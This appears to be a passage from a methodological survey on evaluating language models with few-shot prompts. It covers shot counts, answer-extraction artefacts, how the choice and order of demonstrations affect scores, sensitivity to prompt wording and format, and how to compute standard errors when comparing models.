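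| Qwen2.5 | dataset, rule | – | 3.0 | 14.7 | 52.8 | 72.9 | 81.1 |
| | dataset, follow-up prompt | – | 86.9 | 85.8 | 87.6 | 86.4 | 84.5 |
| | dataset and format instruction, follow-up prompt | – | 83.4 | 84.0 | 82.8 | 82.7 | 81.3 |
| | own solutions | 88.6 | 89.5 | 89.5 | 89.6 | 89.4 | 89.6 |
| | own solutions, step by step | 90.9 | 91.1 | 91.4 | 91.6 | 91.5 | 91.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | dataset, rule | – | 10.6 | 51.6 | 72.9 | 78.4 | 78.8 |
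| | dataset, follow-up prompt | – | 78.0 | 79.0 | 80.2 | 79.8 | 79.3 |
| | dataset and format instruction, follow-up prompt | – | 79.6 | 80.3 | 80.0 | 79.3 | 79.1 |
| | own solutions | 67.3 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 75.8 | 72.8 |
| | own solutions, step by step | 81.4 | 81.1 | 81.9 | 81.2 | 82.0 | 84.4 |

With one dataset demonstration, Qwen2.5 scores 3.0% under the rule and 86.9% under the follow-up prompt, although the solutions are the same. The rule finds no valid answer in 96.5% of them. At 16 shots, that share falls to 4.6% and the score under the rule rises to 81.1%, while the score under the follow-up prompt is slightly lower than at one shot. The model was learning from the examples to write four hash signs, but someone who saw only the scores under the rule would conclude that it was learning arithmetic.

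An evaluator can separate the two effects by splitting the score:

accuracy = share of valid answers × accuracy among valid answers

At one shot, 3.5% of Qwen2.5's answers are valid and 86% of those are correct, which gives an accuracy of 3.0%. At 16 shots, 95.4% are valid and 85% of those are correct, which gives 81.1%. Accuracy among valid answers stays between 83% and 88% at every number of shots, so almost the whole rise comes from the share of valid answers. This split doesn't show what accuracy would be if every answer were valid, because the problems with valid answers may be easier than the rest.

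An instruction describing the answer format fixed most of this without more demonstrations, reducing Qwen2.5's invalid answers under the rule to 0.7% at one shot. But it also lowered the score under the follow-up prompt from 86.9% to 83.4%, so following a format may itself lower performance.

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found that faulty answer extraction made zero-shot prompting look worse than it was. They prompted models to put the final answer inside a LaTeX box, but OpenCompass, an open evaluation toolkit, extracted the last number in the output. Few-shot prompts consistently scored higher than zero-shot prompts under this rule, but lower once the researchers corrected the extraction for zero-shot outputs. They did not correct the few-shot scores in that comparison, but they applied the correction to both kinds of prompt in later experiments.

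The problem also affects classification when a model generates its label. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, tested five instruction-tuned models on 200 AGNews items. At five shots, Llama 3.3 70B had a macro-F1 of 25.6 with their first label-extraction program and 78.5 with a corrected one. They say the first program missed labels inside longer sentences, but the code in their paper would find such labels. Their sample output also exceeds their 20-token limit, which would have cut it off before the label. The cause of the 53-point difference is therefore unclear.

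Dwivedi and Soni measured a macro-F1 of 52.5 for Llama 3.1 8B at zero shots, 86.5 at one and 55.3 at eight. They infer that the model can't express its knowledge without an example of the format. But the low zero-shot score is more likely due to their test setup than to the model, since Guo and colleagues measured 80.9 for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on AGNews without any demonstrations, using a different instruction and a limit of 512 tokens.

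### Do demonstrations still improve reasoning?

Even with reliable extraction, Mathstral scores 83.8% on GSM8K without demonstrations and at most 74.2% with solutions from the dataset. It scores 83.6% with 16 of its own solutions, so the drop seems to come from imitating the human-written solutions rather than from having demonstrations in the prompt. Pushkin and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between guidance and distraction, where guidance adds little for a model that already reasons step by step.

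The evidence that demonstrations hurt Qwen2.5 is weaker than the paper's text suggests. The text gives the model's best score with dataset solutions as 83.4%, against 88.6% with no demonstrations, but a table in the same paper lists a four-shot score of 87.6%, which reduces the gap from about 5 points to 1. Llama 3.1 does better with demonstrations, scoring 67.3% on the problem alone and up to 80.3% with dataset solutions. But adding only the phrase "Let's think step by step" raises its score to 81.4%, so the demonstrations may have done little more than get the model to reason before answering.

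Cheng and colleagues tested a wider range of instruction-tuned models on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. They chose eight demonstrations by each of seven methods, including random selection. Recent models mostly scored no higher with demonstrations than without them. The smallest Llama 3.2 model, with one billion parameters, and the older Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B gained significantly. Size alone is a poor guide to whether a model needs demonstrations, since Qwen2.5-1.5B did best without them and is much smaller than the two older models that gained.

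Cheng and colleagues also replaced half of the words in the demonstrations with "XXX". In most settings this hardly changed the scores of three Qwen2.5 models, and the researchers concluded that strong models tend to ignore the demonstrations. Another of their results suggests that this conclusion is too strong. Llama 3.1 8B got 91 GSM8K problems wrong both with and without demonstrations, another 92 wrong only without them, and another 91 wrong only with eight. The demonstrations therefore changed the result on 183 of 1,319 problems, but changed the total number correct by just one. Any change to a prompt can change some answers, so this doesn't show that the model learned from the demonstrations, but they clearly affected its answers. Mathstral's loss of about 10 points is also hard to reconcile with the claim that models ignore demonstrations.

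For reasoning models, the losses can be larger. *From Harm to Help* (2025) placed long worked solutions to relevant problems in the prompt. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, one demonstration lowered accuracy by 1 to 5%, and three lowered it by 4 to 8%. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the exact size of the losses there is uncertain, but accuracy fell for every model on both tests.

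Some of these models had trained on DeepSeek-R1 solutions in the same style as the demonstrations, so an unfamiliar style can't be the whole explanation, though it was probably the problem for Mathstral. The length of the demonstrations may also contribute. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), accuracy fell from 68.1% to 26.5% when much longer retrieved demonstrations replaced random ones. Using fewer retrieved demonstrations, to match the total length of the random ones, brought accuracy back to about 68.1%. Changing the number of worked solutions also changes the length of the prompt, so evaluators should record both.

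### From tens of demonstrations to thousands

Input windows of 128,000 tokens or more, over 60 times as long as GPT-3's, made many-shot prompting with hundreds or thousands of demonstrations possible. According to *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025), Agarwal and others reported in 2024 that many-shot prompting brought substantial gains over few-shot prompting on various tasks. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) notes that Agarwal and others also found that the largest number of demonstrations may not give the best result.

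The immediate obstacle to using many shots is the computation required. AGNews articles average about 37 words, so 500 demonstrations add roughly 18,700 words to every prompt, or 142 million words over the full test set of 7,600 articles. If all the prompts begin with the same demonstrations, the evaluator can process that part once and reuse the stored computation. In *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025) say many-shot tests often use a single random set of demonstrations partly for this reason and partly because more careful selection brings little improvement at this scale. Their method combines a large stored set with a few demonstrations similar to each test item.

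Performance often stops improving well before the context window is full. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), the performance of four models with up to eight billion parameters rose with more examples, peaked and then declined. Beyond 900 examples, performance dropped sharply even in larger models, though a 14-billion-parameter model declined less than one with seven billion. In contrast, all the models that Zhang and colleagues tested on extraction were still improving between 100 and 500 demonstrations.

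In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) call a loss in performance from too many demonstrations "over-prompting". They tested seven instruction-tuned models with 0 to 160 demonstrations on classifying software requirements as functional (what a system does) or non-functional (such as security or speed). For each test item, they selected the demonstrations with the greatest overlap in distinctive words.

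On PURE, the larger of the two datasets, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B did best with about 5 to 20 demonstrations, then gradually declined as more were added. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, Mistral 7B kept improving, and Llama 3.2 3B got worse from the start. On the other dataset, PROMISE, the two Llama models and Gemma declined much more steeply when they had to choose among 12 classes, but the GPT models did not drop significantly.

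A decline after 20 demonstrations could come from less relevant examples as well as from a longer prompt. The selection method takes the closest matches first, so each added demonstration resembles the test item less. An evaluator could separate the two effects by using randomly chosen demonstrations, whose average relevance stays the same as more are added.

The best number of shots also seems to depend on the labels. Tang and colleagues relabelled PROMISE to follow a newer version of the industry standard, and all the models then reached their best scores with fewer demonstrations. They suggest that the new labels better match what the models learned in training. The relabelling also cut the number of classes from 12 to 9, which could also reduce the number of demonstrations needed.

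Tang and colleagues' comparison with fine-tuned models shows why the number of shots should be fixed before testing. They found the best number of shots for each model on one split of PROMISE, then scored the models by cross-validation on the whole dataset, so the choice depended partly on items later used for testing. Llama 3.1 8B beat the best fine-tuned model by 95% to 94%, a lead small enough that it could come from this choice.

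### Zero-shot or few-shot by default

Pushkin and colleagues argue that zero-shot prompting is the fairer default for models that reason well. A few-shot baseline can understate a model's ability and exaggerate the benefit of a new method. For example, a method that brought Mathstral to 80% on GSM8K would appear to gain about 6 points over the best score with dataset demonstrations, but it would be almost 4 points worse than giving the model only the problem. Zero-shot prompts are also shorter and leave evaluators no demonstrations to select or order, but they make the score depend more on the wording of the instruction and on the answer extractor.

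The case for few-shot prompting is strongest for base models, so the same objection doesn't apply to the eight-shot GSM8K test in DeepSeek's table of base-model results. The results of Cheng and colleagues show that small and older instruction-tuned models can also need demonstrations.

Even a strong model needs demonstrations when the rest of the prompt leaves out essential information. *Learning how to Forget* (2026) uses three classification datasets whose labels are numbers, and only the demonstrations show which number stands for which class. An evaluator could define the numbers in the instruction instead, but many real labelling schemes depend on conventions that are hard to state in full, such as which legal instruments count as non-binding in Skura and colleagues' data.

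Stating a rule may also not be enough if it contradicts what the model has learned. In *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning*, Fioravanti, Zavatteri and colleagues (2026) told models to add before multiplying, so that 3 + 2 × 4 equals 20 instead of 11. The models had serious difficulty with such expressions, but demonstrations helped. Some models did better with simple examples than with ones as complex as the test items.

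The two positions therefore mostly apply to different tasks. GPT-5.2 doesn't need examples of school mathematics problems, but any model needs to be told or shown that a company files refund requests under category 3. An evaluator who can't tell which case applies should test prompts with and without examples on development data (labelled items set aside for such choices).

### A procedure for choosing the number of shots

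1. Write the instruction before adding demonstrations. List every label, describe the answer format and use the model's own chat template. Otherwise the demonstrations may only make up for a poor instruction.
2. Set aside development items that are neither test items nor demonstrations. Dwivedi and Soni estimate that detecting a gain of 4 points in macro-F1 would take at least 700 items in their setting, so a few hundred will reveal only large effects.
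3. Run 0, 1, 4 and 8 shots on the same development items, with several draws for each number above zero. If the score is still rising at eight, try 16 and 32. Repeat the runs for each reasoning mode that the final test will include.
4. At each number of shots, count the invalid answers and the outputs that reached the length limit, and read a sample of the raw text. If the share of invalid answers changes with the number of shots, correct the extractor or the instruction and score all the settings again.
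5. Choose the smallest number of shots whose score is not clearly below the best. Fix it before opening the test set, together with the demonstrations, the extractor and the length limit. Suppose that four settings are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 2 points. Picking the highest of the four test scores would then overstate the result by about 2 points on average. The bias is smaller when the settings share the same test items, because their errors partly coincide.
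6. Report the test score at the chosen number of shots as the main result. Publish the scores at 0, 1, 4 and 8 shots next to it, with the share of invalid answers for each, even if another setting turns out to be better.

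## Drawing and ordering the examples

After choosing the number of shots, an evaluator still has to choose the demonstrations and their order. These choices are usually arbitrary, but they can change the score by more than the difference between two models' scores.

Zhao and colleagues drew ten random sets of four SST-2 reviews as demonstrations and ran the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 with each set in all 24 possible orders. Reordering the same four reviews could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. An evaluator who tried only one order could have reported either number. Testing on more reviews wouldn't have reduced this variation, because every test item shares the same demonstrations in the same order.

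Suppose the scores of two models each vary between draws with a standard deviation of 10 points, as they do on some tasks in the running example, and one model is 5 points better on average. With one independent draw per model, the worse model scores higher 36% of the time. Averaging over five draws per model reduces this to 21%, and averaging over 20 reduces it to 6%.

### Good orders don't carry over

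An order of examples that works well for one model may not work well for another. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tested this with four SST-2 reviews, two of each label, on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of several sizes. One order scored 88.7% with gpt2-xl but 51.6% with the next smaller GPT-2. Across all 24 orders, the rank correlation between the 2.7- and 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 models was 0.05, so knowing which orders suited one model was almost no help in predicting which suited the other. The performance of label patterns, such as two positives followed by two negatives, wasn't consistent across models either.

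Larger models' scores varied less between random sets of demonstrations on some tasks. The largest GPT-3 had a standard deviation of 0.6 points on SST-2, but 7.3 on Subj, which tests whether a model can tell subjective sentences from objective ones. Adding demonstrations didn't reliably reduce this variation, and contextual calibration raised gpt2-xl's scores but didn't eliminate the variation.

Most of the bad orders made the model give nearly every item the same label, which recency bias can cause. Lu and colleagues used this to choose orders without labelled data. The model first generates new inputs in the style of the demonstrations. The evaluator then counts how often each order leads to each label on those inputs, and scores the order by the entropy of the shares p:

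entropy = −Σ p(label) × log p(label)

With two labels, the entropy is 0 if the model always predicts the same label and 0.69 if it predicts each label half the time. Choosing high-entropy orders raised gpt2-xl's average on SST-2 from 66.8% to 81.8%, while choosing by true accuracy gave 86.1%. The method favours an even split, so it could reject a good order on a dataset like CB, where some labels are much more common than others.

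### Order compared with selection

In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of demonstration order and selection on newer models. For each dataset, they drew ten sets of demonstrations, put each set in ten orders and scored all 100 prompts on the same 500 test items. They used eight demonstrations for generation tasks and between 8 and 28 for classification. They calculated the effect of order as the standard deviation of scores across the orders of one set, averaged over the sets. The effect of selection is the standard deviation across sets in the same order, averaged over the orders.

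Overall, the two effects were 1.97 and 2.25 points. By model, they were as follows:

| Model | Order (points) | Selection (points) | Selection ÷ order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.23 | 2.45 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.34 | 1.46 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.29 | 1.66 | 1.29 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.19 | 1.55 | 1.30 |
| Gemma 2B | 2.17 | 2.79 | 1.29 |
| Gemma 7B | 1.61 | 1.70 | 1.06 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.04 | 2.09 | 1.02 |
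| Gemma 2 9B | 1.15 | 1.45 | 1.27 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.57 | 2.62 | 1.67 |
| Llama 3 1B | 1.84 | 2.00 | 1.09 |
| Llama 3 3B | 1.52 | 1.72 | 1.13 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.77 | 3.93 | 1.42 |
| DeepSeek Distill 1.5B | 3.62 | 3.64 | 1.01 |
| DeepSeek Distill 7B | 2.87 | 2.81 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.34 | 1.98 | 0.85 |

Small models tend to vary more, but there are exceptions. The high values for Llama 3 8B come mostly from DBPedia, where it averaged 33% and the 3B version 78%, which suggests that the larger model often failed to give a usable label. Three other models varied more between orders than GPT-5 nano, which Li and colleagues describe as the model most sensitive to order. Their description is true only of its sensitivity to order relative to selection.

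Selection mattered only 9% more than order in classification, but 46% more in generation. On GSM8K, for example, the effects were 2.2 points for selection and 1.4 for order. The classification result depends on how the researchers built the sets. They always used twice as many demonstrations as classes, which suggests two per class, and sorted each set by label before applying a permutation. Under a given permutation, every set would then have the same sequence of labels, so only reordering could move the labels, and choosing different examples couldn't make one label more common. Selection would probably matter more with unbalanced random draws.

 

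Other studies found smaller or less regular effects of order. *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2024), which covers seven text classification tasks, attributes some earlier findings to a failure to separate order from other random choices. After controlling for those choices, it finds no consistent sensitivity to order. The effect depends on the number of classes, the number of examples per class and the prompt format. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) compares five random orders of the same demonstrations in long prompts. Accuracy varied little on classification but remained unstable on reasoning tasks, even for reasoning models.

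An average over many prompts can also hide the effect of order. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), reordering twelve demonstrations left the average margin between answers unchanged, but shifted the margin by more than one nat on half of the prompts. A shift of one nat changes the odds between two answers by a factor of 2.7, enough to reverse a close decision.

### Ways to choose the demonstrations

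Random selection from a labelled pool shows what a user can expect from whatever examples are at hand. The draws are independent, so the spread of their scores estimates the error. But individual draws can be poor. *TraceLLM* (2026), a study of tracing software requirements, tested five random sets with five runs each and found that some sets did better than a zero-shot prompt and others did worse.

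Class-balanced selection randomly draws the same number of examples from each class. This removes the uneven label counts that cause majority-label bias, and it requires no extra work when the pool already has labels. It is a sensible default for classification if the prompt has room for every class.

The set of examples can stay the same for all test items or be redrawn for each one. A fixed set takes less compute and tests a prompt that someone could use in practice. Drawing a new random set for every item averages out the effect of which examples are drawn within one run, but it doesn't show how much the score of a fixed prompt could vary.

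Retrieval picks demonstrations to suit each test item, often the most similar ones in the pool. Using it makes sense when the finished system will also retrieve examples, but the score then depends on the retriever and the pool as well as the model. Some retrievers also add random variation. *PULSE* (2026), for example, trains its retriever on a random sample of the data. Across three random seeds, its four-shot accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 1.8 points with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.6 to 2.6 points with Gemma 2 2B.

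Hand-picked demonstrations can contrast cases that are easy to confuse, as Skura and colleagues' demonstrations did. But an evaluator with one hand-picked set can vary only its order, and so can't tell how much results would vary with other selections.

*Automatic Combination of Sample Selection Strategies for Few-Shot Learning* (Pecher, Srba and colleagues, 2024) compared 23 selection strategies on six text datasets, using five instruction-tuned models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each task had five classes, and the standard prompt contained five examples per class, or 25 in all. Careful selection gained an average of 1.5 points over random selection. The popular strategies of choosing similar or diverse examples did worse than random selection, while choosing examples that are hard for a model to learn during training helped most.

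Combining several strategies raised scores by up to 2.5 points on average. With one demonstration per class (five in total, though the paper calls this one-shot), the advantage over random selection reached 4 points. The advantage shrank as the prompts grew, so careful selection helps mainly in short prompts.

These gains require more labelled examples than the prompt contains. The researchers selected from up to 200 labelled examples per class. A pool of 50 per class worked about as well, but with 10 per class, a typical gain of 2 points fell to about 1.3.

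### The hidden cost of tuning a prompt

An evaluator who uses 1,000 labelled items to choose a five-shot prompt has used 1,005 labels. Perez, Kiela and Cho call this tuned few-shot learning in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*. In true few-shot learning, the evaluator has only the few labelled examples.

"True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models" tested whether five examples are enough to choose a good prompt. One of its methods was cross-validation, which holds out each example in turn, uses the other four as demonstrations and records the probability that the model gives to the held-out answer. It then picks the prompt wording with the best average. The experiments covered nine models and 41 kinds of fact from LAMA, with about 12 wordings for each kind, and averaged over all 120 orders of the examples.

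The chosen wordings scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones and closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average wording and the best. For most model sizes, the chosen wording beat an average one only 56% of the time and had a 27% chance of causing a drop of about 13%. Using up to 40 examples did not consistently improve the results. A published few-shot score with a tuned prompt can therefore be well above what someone with only a few labels would get. Perez and colleagues recommend counting every example that influenced the prompt, including those used for validation.

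Searching for a good order also requires labelled data. Li and colleagues scored 128 orders on 1,000 labelled development items and tested the best-scoring one on separate items. They report that the chosen order reaches over 95% of the best order's accuracy on generation tasks, and that about 250 development items are enough. That percentage overstates the benefit of the search, because a random order already comes close to the best. Averaged over the 11 models tested on GSM8K, a random order scored 42.6%, which is 92% of the best order's accuracy. The chosen order scored 1.7 points higher than a random one and the best order 3.7 points higher, so the search closed slightly less than half of the gap. The order that did best on MATH was no better than an average order on GSM8K.

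When the development set is small, the top prompt may rank first by luck. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) finds that the top prompt often changes under small evaluation budgets and proposes ranking prompts by a lower confidence bound, which is the average score minus an allowance for uncertainty. If one prompt scores 82% with a standard error of 4 points and another scores 80% with a standard error of 1, subtracting one standard error gives 78% and 79%, so the second ranks higher. Penalising uncertainty can't make up for missing data, though. When Perez and colleagues tried a similar penalty, the prompt chosen for the largest GPT-3 beat the average prompt 51% of the time instead of 50%.

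### Wording and format

Scores also vary with the prompt template. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the demonstrations and their order fixed and changed only details such as capital letters, spaces, separators and the numbering of options. They tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76.

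The gap between the highest and lowest scores grows with the number of formats tried. For ten values from a normal distribution, the gap averages about 3.1 standard deviations, so a gap of 7.5 points corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 2.4 points. This is similar to the effects of example order and selection in *Order Matters*, although the models and tasks differ.

Formats also changed which model scored higher. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in a second format 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 items. A significant lead in one format therefore doesn't show that the model would lead in another. Giving every model the same format doesn't solve this problem, because a format that suits one model may not suit another.

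More recent models are still sensitive to small changes to the questions. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions of eight benchmarks without changing the right answers. The table shows the largest drop within each kind of change, in points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks run without demonstrations.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding with extra characters | Added context | Paraphrase |
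|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

A single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, though this includes swaps between models with nearly equal scores. Rankings were steadier with demonstrations. With quotation marks or line breaks added as padding, the rank correlation with the original ranking was 0.63 to 0.67 in zero-shot tests and 0.73 in few-shot tests. But in *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025), going from zero to three shots narrowed the spread across formats for only 10 of 20 models.

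Romanou and colleagues also split the variance in whether answers were correct between item difficulty and changes in the prompt. They attributed about half of the variance to prompt changes for most open models, and over a quarter for the commercial ones. They ran each prompt once, so this share also includes any variation between repeated runs of the same prompt.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma 2 scored between 25% and 90% under label scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote its answer and another language model judged it, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. (The paper reports a range of 17 points for this method, but 12 scores with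 that standard deviation can't span 17 points, so it probably means 1.7.) The change in scoring also raised the average rank correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92 among the four open models.

This comparison changes both how the model answers and how strictly the evaluator marks the answers, so the improvement isn't all due to lenient marking. The results on MATH support the argument more directly, because a program that recognises equivalent expressions gave rankings as stable as the judge's, with correlations of 0.96 for both.

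The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Paraphrases, the changes closest to those Hua and colleagues made, lowered scores by about a point or less for most of the models in *Brittlebench*. Typos damage the question itself, which better scoring may not fix. Individual answers can also change while the average stays stable. When people marked the answers, all 12 templates led to the same verdict on only 73% of questions. Neither study varied the demonstrations, so evaluators still need several draws, even with better scoring.

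### When a fine-tuned model overtakes prompting

Anyone who labels hundreds of examples to improve a prompt could use them to fine-tune a small model instead. In *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) looked for the number of labelled examples at which fine-tuning becomes the better choice. For each setting, they ran fine-tuning 100 times and prompting usually 20 times, with different random seeds.

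The table gives the number of labels the best fine-tuned model needed to outperform prompting. The first number in each cell is where its average score overtakes prompting's. The second is where its average minus one standard deviation exceeds prompting's average plus one standard deviation.

| Dataset | Against zero-shot prompts | Against few-shot prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 350 → 900 | 9,000 → 20,000 |
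| MRPC (same meaning or not) | 350 → 500 | 375 → 700 |
| CoLA (grammatical or not) | 350 → 700 | 500 → never |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 4,250 → 6,000 | 5,000 → never |
| AGNews | 40 → 60 | 300 → 800 |
| TREC | 30 → 50 | 250 → 600 |
| SNIPS (requests to a voice assistant) | 30 → 40 | 50 → never |
| DBPedia | 40 → 40 | 50 → 100 |

"Never" means that even the full training set wasn't enough. Allowing for the spread raised the number of labels by 100 to 200% on average, and most of the spread came from the random choice of demonstrations. This higher number matters to someone who will run each method only once. An evaluator who averages many draws can detect a smaller advantage.

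The paper's headline figure of 100 labels is an average over models and tasks. Fine-tuning needs fewer than 100 labels to overtake few-shot prompting on only two of the eight datasets. The prompted models date from 2024 or earlier, and stronger ones would probably raise the number of labels needed. Still, the 1,000 labels used to search for a good order would have been enough for the average fine-tuned score to overtake few-shot prompting on six of the eight datasets.

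### A procedure for the draws

1. Set aside a labelled pool for demonstrations, and write down the selection rule before scoring anything. For classification, use balanced random draws unless the finished system will choose its examples differently.
2. Run a pilot of ten draws on development items and compute the standard deviation s. The number of draws needed for a standard error of t is (s/t)². If s is 5 points and t is 1, that means 25 draws. Five draws are too few for a pilot, because the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. With ten, the range is 0.7 to 1.8.
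3. Use at least ten draws in the final test, even if the formula gives fewer. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) recommends adding runs until the estimate reaches a preset precision or the budget runs out. The stopping rule must depend only on precision, never on which model is ahead.
4. Take a new set and a new order for each draw. If selection and order each contribute an independent standard deviation of 5 points, 25 fresh draws give a standard error of 1.4 points, while five sets in five orders each give 2.4. Reusing sets is worthwhile only for measuring the two effects separately.
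5. Give every model the same list of draws, as *SEAM* (2024) does with its randomly sampled prompts. This prevents one model from getting better examples. It reduces the noise in the comparison only if the same draws suit both models, and the results of Lu and colleagues suggest that they often don't.
6. Spread the draws evenly over several reasonable templates, and check the answer extractor on each one.
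7. Publish the seeds, the identifiers of the demonstrations in order, the templates and the score of every draw. A seed alone may not reproduce a draw after a software update. Report the average and standard deviation as the main result, with the total number of labels used to choose the prompt.

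## Testing whether a difference between two models exceeds the noise

Dakle and colleagues report that BLOOM models beat GPT-type models in extraction by an average of 0.8 points at one shot, 1.18 at four and 0.6 at eight. Such gaps are evidence of a difference between the models only if they are larger than the differences in score we would expect from repeating the test with other questions, other demonstrations or no changes at all.

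### Three kinds of noise

Item noise comes from the choice of test items. A test set is a sample of the questions someone could have asked, and another sample might suit the model slightly better or worse. If a model gets a share p of N independent items right, the standard error is

SE(items) = √(p(1 − p)/N)

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 6.7 points on CB, 3.0 on RTE, 2.2 on TREC and 0.6 on AGNews. About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so a CB score near 50% has a margin of error of 13 points either way.

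Draw noise comes from the choice and order of the demonstrations. If the scores of single draws have a standard deviation s, the average of m independent draws has a standard error of

SE(draws) = s/√m

The number of items doesn't appear in this formula because all the items in a run share the same demonstrations.

For example, gpt-neo averages 66.8% on AGNews at four shots, with a standard deviation of 9.3 points across five draws. Item noise contributes a standard error of only 0.5 points, while draw noise contributes 4.7. Testing on four times as many articles would therefore barely change the total standard error, but using four times as many draws would halve it. The formula assumes that s was computed by dividing by m − 1, but the printed values on CB and MIT Award fit division by m, so with five draws the standard error from draw noise is half the printed standard deviation.

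On CB, by contrast, the spread between draws can understate the noise. At eight shots, gpt2-medium averages 50.4% with a standard deviation of only 1.7 points. But all five draws use the same 56 passages, so if those passages happen to suit the model, all five scores are too high and the spread between them doesn't reveal the error. The standard error from the draws is 0.9 points, while item noise can add as much as 6.7 points.

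Prediction noise arises when a model samples its answers at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The running example should have none, because label scoring and greedy decoding always choose the most probable answer. In practice, the results of these methods can still vary with the hardware and software. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a study that found standard deviations of up to nine points across supposedly deterministic runs.

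With K answers per item in each draw, the three noises combine as follows:

SE² = (item variance)/N + (draw variance)/m + (prediction variance)/(N × m × K)

Another term, for items that respond differently to different draws, shrinks as N × m grows. If each item has only one sampled answer, p(1 − p) already includes both item and prediction variance, so adding prediction noise separately would count it twice.

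Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates how much sampling several answers per question can reduce variance. If a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, the item variance is 1/12 and the prediction variance is 1/6. Sampling two answers per question instead of one then reduces the total variance by a third, and sampling four reduces it by half. The reduction can't exceed two-thirds, because extra answers don't reduce the item variance.

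Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, doesn't reduce the total variance in this example. At temperature zero, the model gets each true-or-false question either always right or always wrong. The prediction variance disappears, but the item variance triples to 1/4, which was the total before, and averaging repeated answers can no longer reduce it. Miller therefore advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise.

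### Comparing models on the same items

If two models answer different questions, the standard error of the gap between their scores is

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

Usually they answer the same questions and find many of the same ones hard. A paired comparison uses this overlap. If r is the correlation between their item scores, then

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

When answers are simply right or wrong, it's enough to count the items on which the models disagree. Let a be the number that only model A gets right and b the number that only model B gets right. The gap is (a − b)/N, and its standard error is

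SE(A − B) = √(a + b − (a − b)²/N) / N

The same formula also applies when comparing two prompts on one model. In the GSM8K test by Cheng and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B solved 92 of the 1,319 problems only with demonstrations and 91 only without them. The difference is 0.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.0. The standard error would have been 1.3 if the two runs had used separate sets of problems.

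With few disagreements, an exact sign test is safer. It gives the probability, called the p-value, that fair coin flips would split the disagreements at least as unevenly. Suppose only model A is right on nine CB passages and only model B is right on three. The gap is 10.7 points, but 12 coin flips would split at least as unevenly as nine to three 15% of the time. The p-value is therefore 0.15, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

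Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured how much pairing and averaging help in practice, using more than 100,000 pairs of models. The method splits the variance of the difference between two models into two parts:

total variance = variance across questions of the expected difference + average variance from resampling the answers

The first part, which Wang calls data noise, corresponds to item noise, and the second is prediction noise. The table shows typical values for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, when the models score about 50%.

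| Comparison | Standard error of the gap (points) | Smallest significant gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, with averaged answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, with averaged answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

The first row follows from the formulas above. √(0.25/164) is 3.9 points, multiplying by √2 gives 5.5 for the gap, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives 11. Pairing removes much of the item noise, and averaging many answers per question removes most of the prediction noise. Doing only one leaves the other noise in place, so combining them helps much more.

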